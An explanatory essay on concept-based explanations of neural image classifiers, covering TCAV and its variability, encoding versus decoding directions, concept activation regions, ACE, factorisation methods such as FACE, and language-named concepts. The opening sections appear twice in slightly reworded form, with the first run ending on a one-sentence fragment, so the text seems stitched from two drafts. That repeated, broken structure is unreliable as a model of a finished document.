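# Explaining neural classifiers by the concepts present or absent in an input

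## What a concept-based explanation claims

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural classifier's output in terms of things people can name. A neural classifier sorts inputs into classes, for instance photographs into animal species, by passing them through successive layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers in that arithmetic, but there are usually millions of them, and reading them doesn't show why a photograph was classified as "fox". A concept-based explanation could be that the red coat and long snout counted for "fox" and the collar counted against it. The absence of a concept can also count. If stripes lower the score for "lion", a coat without stripes supports that answer.

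The concepts covered in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), include attributes that people define in advance, such as a beak; clusters of similar images that an algorithm finds inside the network; typical training images, or parts of them; and phrases from written descriptions of a class. In each case the explanation treats the concept as one unit, which people can name or at least recognise. Most of the work concerns images of everyday things, but *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) mentions studies in which the texture of cell nuclei mattered for detecting tumour tissue, and the eye of the storm for predicting Category 4 cyclones.

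### Encoder, head and class score

Most concept explanations start by cutting the classifier in two. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the prediction as

ŷ = g(f(x)),

where x is the image, f is the encoder (they call it the backbone), g is the head and ŷ is the predicted class. The encoder turns the image into activations, the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for one input. In the image networks described by Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, the encoder produces such a list for every region of the image. Averaging over the regions leaves a single list, and the head works from that list alone.

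The head turns the activations into one number per class, the class score, which the technical literature calls a logit. The usual last step is a weighted sum. If z is the list of activations, the score for class k is

s_k = w_k · z + b_k,

which means: multiply each activation by the weight that class k gives it, add up the products, and add a constant. The class with the highest score wins, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. A sum is easy to divide into parts, which is one reason so many explanations deal with the score and leave the probability alone.

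Concepts enter the explanation where the encoder passes its output to the head. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) describe two steps. The explainer first finds how the network encodes the concept, typically as a direction in the space of activations, and then measures how the concept affects the output. To give each image a concept score, they use the cosine of the angle between its activations and the concept direction, which can be positive, zero or negative.

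### Where the evidence lies and what it is

The older and more familiar explanation is the heat map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the class score. A heat map of the fox photograph might highlight the animal's head. This shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or the length of the snout, since all three are in the same place. A concept explanation identifies which of these features mattered to the score. The method of Akash and colleagues combines both kinds of explanation. For an electric guitar, it returns "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", each with its own heat map.

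Yeh and colleagues recount an experiment by Been Kim and colleagues that tested how much naming concepts helps people understand what a model relies on. Kim's team put captions on photographs, so that a picture of a cab carried the word "cab". They trained some models that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object, and confirmed which was which by supplying only one of the two. Fifty people then looked at heat maps for one model of each sort and guessed what each depended on. Only 52% guessed correctly, which is about chance. Given concept scores instead, people were almost always right. The result is striking, but the test somewhat favors concept scores, because the experimenters already knew that each model relied on either the caption or the object and supplied exactly those two concepts. An auditor of an unfamiliar classifier would not have so short a list.

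The concept scores in that experiment came from testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For a given class, TCAV measures the share of training images whose class score rises when their activations move a tiny step in the concept's direction, so it explains the class as a whole. If the red coat raises the "fox" score in 90% of fox images, it may still not have raised the score of a particular fox image, which could be among the other 10%. A class-level explanation is more useful to a developer looking for a bias that runs through a whole class, but a doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a patient's scan needs an explanation of that one prediction.

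Concepts can be introduced after training or built into the model. TCAV analyses a trained network that was not designed around concepts. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts concepts first and then predicts the class from them, which seems safer because the concepts are part of how it reaches its answer. Akash and colleagues point out that converting an existing classifier into such a model means replacing its head with a newly trained one, so the explanation no longer concerns the model in use.

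### Three claims in one explanation

Someone who explains a prediction by saying "fox, because of the red coat and the long snout" is making three claims. The first (tracking) is that the number labelled "red coat" rises and falls with red coats. The second (use) is that the class score depends on that number. The third (sufficiency) is that the coat and snout together account for the output, with nothing important left out. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

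Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains why tracking shouldn't be taken for granted, although the label makes it the easiest to assume. Researchers usually identify a concept by its instances, either by collecting example images or by looking at the image regions that most excite a neuron. But any set of instances fits many descriptions. A neuron that responds to aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and if the only shiny tubes in the examples are aeroplanes, the examples can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

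Even when a model correctly reports the colour of a bird's wing, it may be relying on something other than the wing. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests for this on CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs with marked body parts. When a concept is present in a photograph and the model correctly reports it, the test finds the point where the concept's activation peaks and checks whether that point is near the right part of the bird. The results show that a model can have high concept accuracy even when the activations peak in the wrong place.

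A common mistake is to conclude that a model relies on a concept because the concept can be found in its activations. Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that this inference can be badly wrong. They trained a vision transformer, which keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of an image, to count black shapes on a grid. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the count from a single patch's activations, and they transplanted activations from one image into the processing of another to see whether the model's answer changed.

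In the final layers, the probes read the count from patches containing an object with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but transplants did change the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced an object's activations in a one-object image with those of the same object in a two-object image, the answer went from 1 to 2. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the network uses the information. This result from one network on artificial images is enough to refute the general inference from "present" to "used", but it doesn't show how often the inference fails in ordinary classifiers.

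Sensitivity measures such as TCAV come closer to showing which concepts a classifier uses, but they can still identify the wrong one. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, and a set of photographs in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together, leading the method to report that "cat" matters. Changing the animal while keeping its colour would reveal the error, because the output would not change. One could equally call this a failure of tracking, since the direction labelled "cat" is partly a direction for whiteness.

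People tend to infer too much even from a successful intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If changing a component changes the output, the component is relevant, but several accounts of what it does remain possible. The size of the change can also mislead. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the measured effect reflects their response as well as the loss of the disabled part.

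Sufficiency concerns the whole list. Yeh and colleagues measure it with a completeness score. They discard the activations, keep only the concept scores, and find the best way of rebuilding the activations from those scores so that the original head can classify them. Then

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the concept scores alone get 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. In extreme cases, omitting one concept can make a list worthless. Suppose the input is a row of yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, and the model outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are on. Completeness is 1 if the list includes every feature, but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the missing feature reverses the answer half the time.

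A list of concepts could have high completeness, reproducing the model's answers very well, even if every label on it were wrong. Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction in the activations carries some predictive information, and Räz observes that searching for complete sets of concepts gives little control over whether the concepts are meaningful.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

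These checks aim to measure what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two apart. The paper is about language models, but its argument also applies to images. Its worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

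It's tempting to test an explanation by asking whether it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg have a neat counterexample. Imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Users soon do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights have no connection to how the model reached any answer. Asking people to rate the explanations is no better, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would have no need of the explanation. (The caption experiment escapes part of this objection: the experimenters had established separately what each model relied on, so there was a right answer to guess.)

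Concepts make the problem worse, I would say, if anything, than heat maps do.

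## What a concept-based explanation claims

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural classifier's output in terms of things people can name. A neural classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into animal species, by passing them through successive layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples fixes the numbers in that arithmetic. There are usually millions of them, and reading them does not show why a photograph was classified as "fox". A concept-based explanation might be that the red coat and the long snout counted for "fox" and the collar counted against it. The absence of a concept can also count. If stripes lower the score for "lion", a coat without stripes supports "lion".

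The concepts described in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), include attributes that people define in advance, such as a beak; clusters of similar images that an algorithm finds inside the network; typical training images, or parts of them; and phrases from written descriptions of a class. In each case the explanation treats the concept as one unit, which people can name or at least recognise. Most of the work concerns images of everyday things, but the approach has also been used in medicine and meteorology. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) mentions studies in which the texture of cell nuclei mattered for detecting tumour tissue, and the eye of the storm for predicting Category 4 cyclones.

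### Encoder, head and class score

Most concept explanations start by cutting the classifier in two. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the prediction as

ŷ = g(f(x)),

where x is the image, f is the encoder (they call it the backbone), g is the head and ŷ is the predicted class. The encoder turns the image into activations, the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for one input. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, work with image networks whose encoder produces such a list for every region of the image. Averaging over the regions leaves a single list, and the head works from that list alone.

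The head turns the activations into one number per class, the class score, which the technical literature calls a logit. The usual last step is a weighted sum. If z is the list of activations, the score for class k is

s_k = w_k · z + b_k,

which means: multiply each activation by the weight it has for class k, add up the products, and add a constant. The class with the highest score wins, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. A sum is easy to divide into parts, which is one reason to explain the score and leave the probability alone.

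Concept-based explanations use the activations that the encoder passes to the head. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. The explainer first finds how the network encodes a concept, typically as a direction in activation space, and then measures how the concept affects the output. The direction gives each image a concept score, which the paper computes as the cosine of the angle between the image's activations and that direction, so the score can be positive, zero or negative.

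### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A heat map, a more familiar kind of explanation, colours each pixel by its importance for the class score. A heat map of the fox photograph might highlight the animal's head. This shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or the length of the snout, which are all in the same place. A concept explanation identifies which of these features mattered. Some methods combine the two. For an electric guitar, the method of Akash and colleagues returns "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", each with its own heat map.

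Naming concepts helped people identify what a model relied on in an experiment by Been Kim and colleagues, which Yeh and colleagues recount. The experiment used photographs with captions, so that a picture of a cab carried the word "cab". The experimenters trained some models that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object, and confirmed which was which by supplying only one of the two. Fifty people then looked at heat maps for one model of each sort and guessed what the model depended on. Only 52% guessed correctly, which is about chance. When people saw the results of a concept method, they were almost always right. The comparison slightly favors concepts, because the experimenters already knew that the choice lay between caption and object, and someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier would not have so short a list.

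That experiment used testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For a given class, TCAV measures the share of training images whose class score rises when their activations move a tiny step in the concept's direction. It therefore explains a whole class, not a single prediction. If the red coat raises the "fox" score in 90% of fox images, it may still not have raised the score for a particular image, which could be among the other 10%. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a patient's scan needs an explanation of that prediction. Class-level explanations are more useful to a developer looking for a bias that affects a whole class.

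Methods also differ in when they introduce the concepts. TCAV does so after training, on a network that may not have been designed with concepts in mind. Other methods build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts concepts first and then predicts the class from them. This seems safer because the model uses the concepts to reach its answer, but Akash and colleagues point out that such a model replaces the original head with a newly trained predictor, so the explanation no longer concerns the classifier in use.

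### Three claims in one explanation

Someone who explains a prediction by saying "fox, because of the red coat and the long snout" is making three claims. The first is about tracking, that the number labelled "red coat" rises and falls with red coats. The second is about use, that the class score depends on that number. The third is about sufficiency, that the coat and snout together account for the output, with nothing important left out. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

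A label doesn't establish tracking, though it makes tracking the easiest claim to take for granted. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) explains why. Researchers usually specify a concept by its instances, either by collecting example images or by looking at the image regions that most excite a neuron. But any set of instances fits many descriptions. A neuron that responds to aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and if the only shiny tubes in the examples are aeroplanes, the examples can't distinguish the two readings.

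*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that high accuracy in predicting concepts did not guarantee that a concept's activation peaked in the right part of the image. The test used CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs with marked body parts. For concepts that were present in a photograph and correctly predicted, it checked whether the activation peaked near the relevant part of the bird. The result depended largely on whether the concept labels used in training described each photograph or only the species as a whole.

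The common mistake in claims about use is to conclude that a model relies on a concept because the concept can be found in its activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how wrong this conclusion can be. They trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image, to count black shapes on a grid. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the count from the activations of a single patch. They also transplanted activations at that layer from one image into the processing of another to see whether the answer changed.

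Huang and Chang took the activations of one object from an image with two objects and put them in place of the same object's activations in an image with one. In the final layers, this didn't change the network's answer, although probes could read the count from patches containing an object with over 90% accuracy. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the transplant changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a network may not use the information a probe finds, and may use information the probe has difficulty reading. This experiment covered one network on artificial images. It shows that we can't generally infer that information is used because it is present, but it doesn't show how often that inference fails in ordinary classifiers.

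Sensitivity measures such as TCAV come closer to showing whether a classifier uses a concept, but they can still credit the wrong one. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, and a set of photographs in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together, making "cat" appear to matter. An intervention that changed the animal but kept the colour would expose the error, because the output would stay the same. One could equally call this a failure of tracking, since the direction labelled "cat" partly represents whiteness.

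People tend to read too much into even a successful intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If changing a component changes the output, the component is relevant, but several accounts of what it does remain possible. The size of the change can also mislead. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the measured effect depends on them too.

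Sufficiency concerns the whole list. Yeh and colleagues measure it with a completeness score. They discard the activations, keep only the concept scores, and look for the best way of rebuilding activations from those scores so that the original head can classify them. Then

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the concept scores alone get 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. Omitting a single concept can reduce completeness to 0. Suppose the input is a row of yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, and the model outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are on. Completeness is 1 when the list of concepts includes every feature, but 0 when any one is missing, because the missing feature reverses the answer half the time and the rest predict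 it no better than guessing.

High completeness does not show that the concepts are named correctly, since a list of concepts could reproduce the model's answers very well even if every label on it were wrong. Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction in the activations carries some predictive information, and Räz observes that searching for complete sets of concepts gives little control over whether the concepts mean anything.

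### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but false. The paper is about language models, but its argument also applies to images.

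An explanation can help people without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. The caption experiment avoids part of this objection because the experimenters had separately established what each model relied on and could check people's guesses against it.

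A plausible concept-based explanation is especially easy to mistake for a faithful one, because a good concept name is persuasive in itself. "Long snout" sounds like the right explanation for a fox because foxes have long snouts, even if the classifier relies on the snow in the background. In that case, the faithful explanation is "snow", which will look absurd to anyone who judges it by what a sensible model should use.

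Jacovi and Goldberg also think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. They don't require perfection, because an explanation is simpler than the model and so must go wrong somewhere, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or kinds of input.

### Stable and discriminative concepts

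One can assess a concept's value as evidence before examining what a network does with it. A concept is stable in a class if nearly all members of the class have it, or nearly none do. It is discriminative if its presence or absence helps to tell one class from another. In an example from Räz, cats and dogs both lack horns, so horns are a stable concept in both classes. The absence of horns helps to tell a cat from a cow, but not from a dog.

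Bits put numbers on this. With two equally common classes, A and B, a person who has not yet looked at the image faces one bit of uncertainty about the class. Suppose a concept occurs in 95% of class A and 5% of class B. On finding it, the person can be 95% sure of A, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If the concept is missing, the person can be 95% sure of B, and the same 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. The concept therefore carries about 0.71 bits about the class. If it instead occurred in 95% of both classes, it would be just as stable in A but carry no information, because the odds would be even whether it was present or missing. A concept can also discriminate without being stable. For example, one that occurs in half of class A and never in class B carries about 0.31 bits. These figures describe the images, not whether a given network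 uses the concept.

"Stable" has other meanings in this literature, and a concept can be stable in one of them and unstable in another. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, study interaction concepts, sets of input parts that change the class score only when all the parts are present together, as eyes, nose and mouth might do for "face". They take m images of one class and count those in which the concept noticeably raises the score (m⁺) and those in which it noticeably lowers it (m⁻). From these counts they compute

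α = (m⁺ + m⁻) / m and β = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻).

The frequency α is the share of the class in which the concept has a noticeable effect. This is stricter than how often the concept occurs, since every motorbike in a class may have a front wheel that makes no difference to the score. The ratio β measures how consistently the effect has the same sign. If a concept has a noticeable effect in 80 of 100 motorbikes, raising the score in 60 and lowering it in 20, then α is 0.8 and β is 0.75. The minimum β, 0.5, means that the concept raises the score as often as it lowers it. Li and Zhang call β "discrimination power", which is confusing because β involves no comparison with any other class.

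Stability can also refer to how little a concept's effect changes when a single image is altered slightly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, make small changes to an input to mislead the network and count how many noticeable effects switch sign. They also add random noise and measure how widely each effect varies. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, make a similar comparison across different small amounts of noise. In both studies, concepts made of a few input parts were more stable than concepts made of many.

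## How concepts are found inside a trained network

Measuring a concept's effect on a class score requires first finding the concept in the network's activations. One way is to choose a concept, collect images that show it, and look for what their activations have in common. Another, which doesn't require choosing a concept in advance, is to have an algorithm group the activations and then look at the images behind each group. Other methods start from phrases and use a model trained on captioned images to match the phrases with activations. All of these methods depend on a probe set, the images that the explainer runs through the trained network to find or name concepts.

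### A direction from labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the method behind the caption experiment. The user supplies pictures that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart. Like the head, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations. It labels a picture "striped" if the sum passes a threshold. The boundary between the two labels is flat, and the weights form an arrow at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side. This arrow, called the boundary's normal vector, is the concept direction v. For the "dumbbell" class, 30 pictures per concept were enough for TCAV to rank arms above the other concepts tried.

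The next step measures how the class score responds to a tiny move along v. For an image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, h_k is the rest of the network up to the score for class k, and ∇h_k lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is then

TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k).

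How far the class score rises makes no difference.

The TCAV score depends on the choice of layer. Just before a head that computes a weighted sum, ∇h_k is the same list of weights for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity and TCAV can only be 0 or 1. Scores between 0 and 1 have to come from earlier layers. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) summarises work by Nicolson and colleagues, who found that different layers can give different directions for the same concept. They also found that the directions for related concepts overlap, and that a direction can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

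Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrain the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the average expected for a random direction. For zebras, this removed "dotted", which had scored high in one layer. But with so many runs, even a small difference from 0.5 can pass the test. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A consistent score also doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes. They count this as a sign that the direction works, but it also suggests that the direction partly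 represents suits.

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a single run can mislead, since the same analysis may give a TCAV score of 0.7 with one draw of random pictures and 0.5 with another. They prove that the variance of the concept direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score, however, may keep varying however large N is. If a concept has no real effect on an image's score, its estimated sensitivity is zero plus some noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative even when the noise is very small.

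*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the count of signs with a smooth score. Each image contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, and α sets how steeply it rises. An image with no sensitivity then counts as a half in every run. Under a Gaussian model, one choice of α lets a single direction trained on all the examples give the same average as many separate runs, with no more variance. This makes the result more repeatable, which is useful, but the result can be repeatable even when the direction tracks the wrong thing.

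### Reading a concept and changing it

The weights that best separate striped from unstriped pictures can point in a different direction from the one in which stripes change the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to distractors, which are anything else that varies in the examples. Suppose a layer has just two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and don't change the second, while bright light raises both by the same amount. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the effect of the light, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0).

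TCAV can give a badly wrong result here. Suppose the class score equals the second activation, which stripes don't affect. The sensitivity along (1, −1) is then −1 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to count against the class. This result would be the same in every run and would pass the significance test.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat these as two directions with different jobs. For a single concept, they write the activations as

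x = αs + βd,

where s is the encoding direction, α is how much of the concept is present, and βd is the distractor's part. (This α has nothing to do with the one in α-TCAV.) A decoding direction w with w · s = 1 and w · d = 0 recovers the amount, since w · x = α. In the example, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). The decoding direction is the one for finding where a concept is present. To find out how the prediction responds to more or less of it, one has to move along the encoding direction.

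Given the readings z = w · x, the encoding direction follows from

s = cov[x, z] / var[z],

which measures how each activation varies with the reading. Pahde and colleagues apply the same formula to yes-or-no labels, where it reduces to something very simple: the average activations of pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example this gives (1, 0), provided the striped pictures are no brighter than the others.

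To check this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in the training images, such as a timestamp on some of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer collection. They then compared the activations for pictures with and without the timestamp to see which way they moved. In one widely used image network, the difference of averages was closer to this true direction than the classifier's weights were, at every convolutional layer and in all three collections they tried. The classifier's weights were better at telling the examples apart, which is what they were trained to do.

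### Concepts that need a region

Some concepts have no single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose its activations put the four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. The network can recognise every class because a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, but no linear classifier can find "striped" because no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. Training does not require such a line to exist, since the network never saw a label for stripes.

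Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. They use a kernel κ, a function that is large when two lists of activations are close together, and define the concept density at a point h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, examples with the concept) − average of κ(h, examples without it).

Where ρ is positive, most of the surrounding examples have the concept. In practice, a support vector classifier trained with this kernel draws the boundary using only some of the examples. The concept activation region is everything on the positive side of the boundary, and it can have several separate pieces, such as one around the tigers and another around the zebras. The score for a class, TCAR, is the share of its images that fall inside the region.

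Regions matched human labels much better than directions did. On handwritten digits, TCAR scores, which use regions, had a correlation of 1.00 with the true share of each class that showed a concept, against 0.60 for TCAV, which uses directions. On bird photographs, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.52. The comparison is not quite fair to TCAV, which measures whether the class score responds to a concept such as yellow wings, rather than how many birds have them. A region is therefore better evidence that the network represents a concept, but a high TCAR score is not evidence that the network uses the concept to classify inputs.

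The same gap affects their medical example. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that they could identify each patient's tumour grade from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. The grade was not an input, but doctors compute it from two scores that were, so it's not very surprising that the activations contain it.

### Discovery without labels

All of these methods test concepts that somebody thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which needs only a trained classifier and some pictures of one class; 50 were enough in the paper's experiments. ACE segments each picture three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, computes its activations, and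 clusters segments with similar activations. After discarding the segments far from the centre of their cluster, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the concepts, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. ACE also found a concept that a person might not have thought to test. The players' jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey.

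ACE's weak point is how it prepares segments for the network. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object that ACE distorts a segment's shape, loses its scale and fills the space around it with a flat colour, all of which can affect the activations. Their method cuts out objects with a separate segmentation model and masks the surroundings inside the network, layer by layer. It also lets a concept occupy several directions and keeps a remainder for whatever no concept covers. ACE has no remainder, so its users can't tell how much was lost with the discarded segments.

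Another family of methods skips the clustering and factorises the activations. Let A be a table with one row for each of n images and one column for each of p activations, none of them negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller tables, U with n rows and r columns and W with p rows and r columns, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ, by minimising ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all entries. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives how much of each of the r concepts one image contains. If the directions are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), an image with activations (2, 1, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second.

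Because the factorisation has no negative values, concepts can only add up. This helps keep them readable, but it also means the factorisation can't represent a concept whose presence lowers an activation. These methods, like ACE, usually work on images of one class, so they can't find concepts that the class lacks. For example, they won't find stripes in photographs of lions, even if the absence of stripes is a large part of why the network classifies them as lions.

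### Keeping the original predictions

A factorisation can reproduce the activations closely and still change the network's answer, because a small error may fall on an activation to which the head gives a large weight. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with images that a network had classified correctly. When the network's head received the activations UWᵀ reconstructed by CRAFT, an earlier factorisation method, it still classified only 40% of the images in the "train" class correctly.

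FACE adds a penalty for such changes:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, q is the list it computes from the reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

The KL divergence is zero when the network and the reconstruction give the same class probabilities. If the network gives two classes 90% and 10% and the reconstruction gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL), which is about 0.67 here. The actual total is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

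With FACE, every image in that test kept its class. Bhusal and colleagues also compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, another factorisation method, on two networks and three image collections. FACE had the lowest divergence in all six cases, though the margin varied a lot. For ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the divergence on one network was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. On the other network, it was 0.221, 0.400 and 0.469. Because of the penalty, FACE often reconstructed the activations themselves less accurately.

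FACE optimises for low divergence, so a win on that measure is expected. A deletion test provides better evidence by measuring how far accuracy falls as the concepts rated most important are removed. On the first ImageNet comparison, FACE scored 0.891, against 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. Its lead over CRAFT was smaller on photographs of faces, where the scores were 0.635 and 0.604. The method also needs tuning. Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵ for everyday photographs and 10⁵ for faces. They did not test whether people understand the resulting concepts.

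Even with the penalty, different concepts can give exactly the same reconstruction. Take the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) again and replace the second with (1, 1, 2). The image with activations (2, 1, 3) now contains one unit of each. The same replacement works for every image that had at least as much of the first concept as of the second. The reconstruction error and the predictions don't change, so the penalty can't determine which pair of concepts is right. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network actually relies on the face. It may well do so, but matching the network's predictions is not enough to establish it.

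### Names from language

Clusters and factors come without names, but a vision-language model such as CLIP can supply them. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers, with a smaller angle between the lists when a phrase fits an image better. If another model learns to convert a classifier's activations into lists of this kind, the phrase with the nearest list provides a name, even for a concept that nobody has collected examples of. Akash and colleagues describe one such method, LaViSE, which names individual filters (units that respond to one pattern across the image). They object that it never tests whether the named pattern is responsible for any prediction. The converter can also make errors, so a wrong name may come from the converter rather than the classifier.

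Their alternative, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), puts the names in before the factorisation. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A filter removes phrases that contain the class name and phrases that nearly repeat one another. To locate a concept, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the picture, and CLIP scores how well each marked picture fits the phrase. This gives every phrase a map of scores, and together the maps form a table S, with one row per image region and one column per phrase. LAD then solves

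minimise ½‖Ā − SWᵀ‖² with W ≥ 0,

where Ā holds the classifier's activations for the same regions. Ordinary factorisation would learn both tables. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only W, so each direction in W belongs to a phrase from the start.

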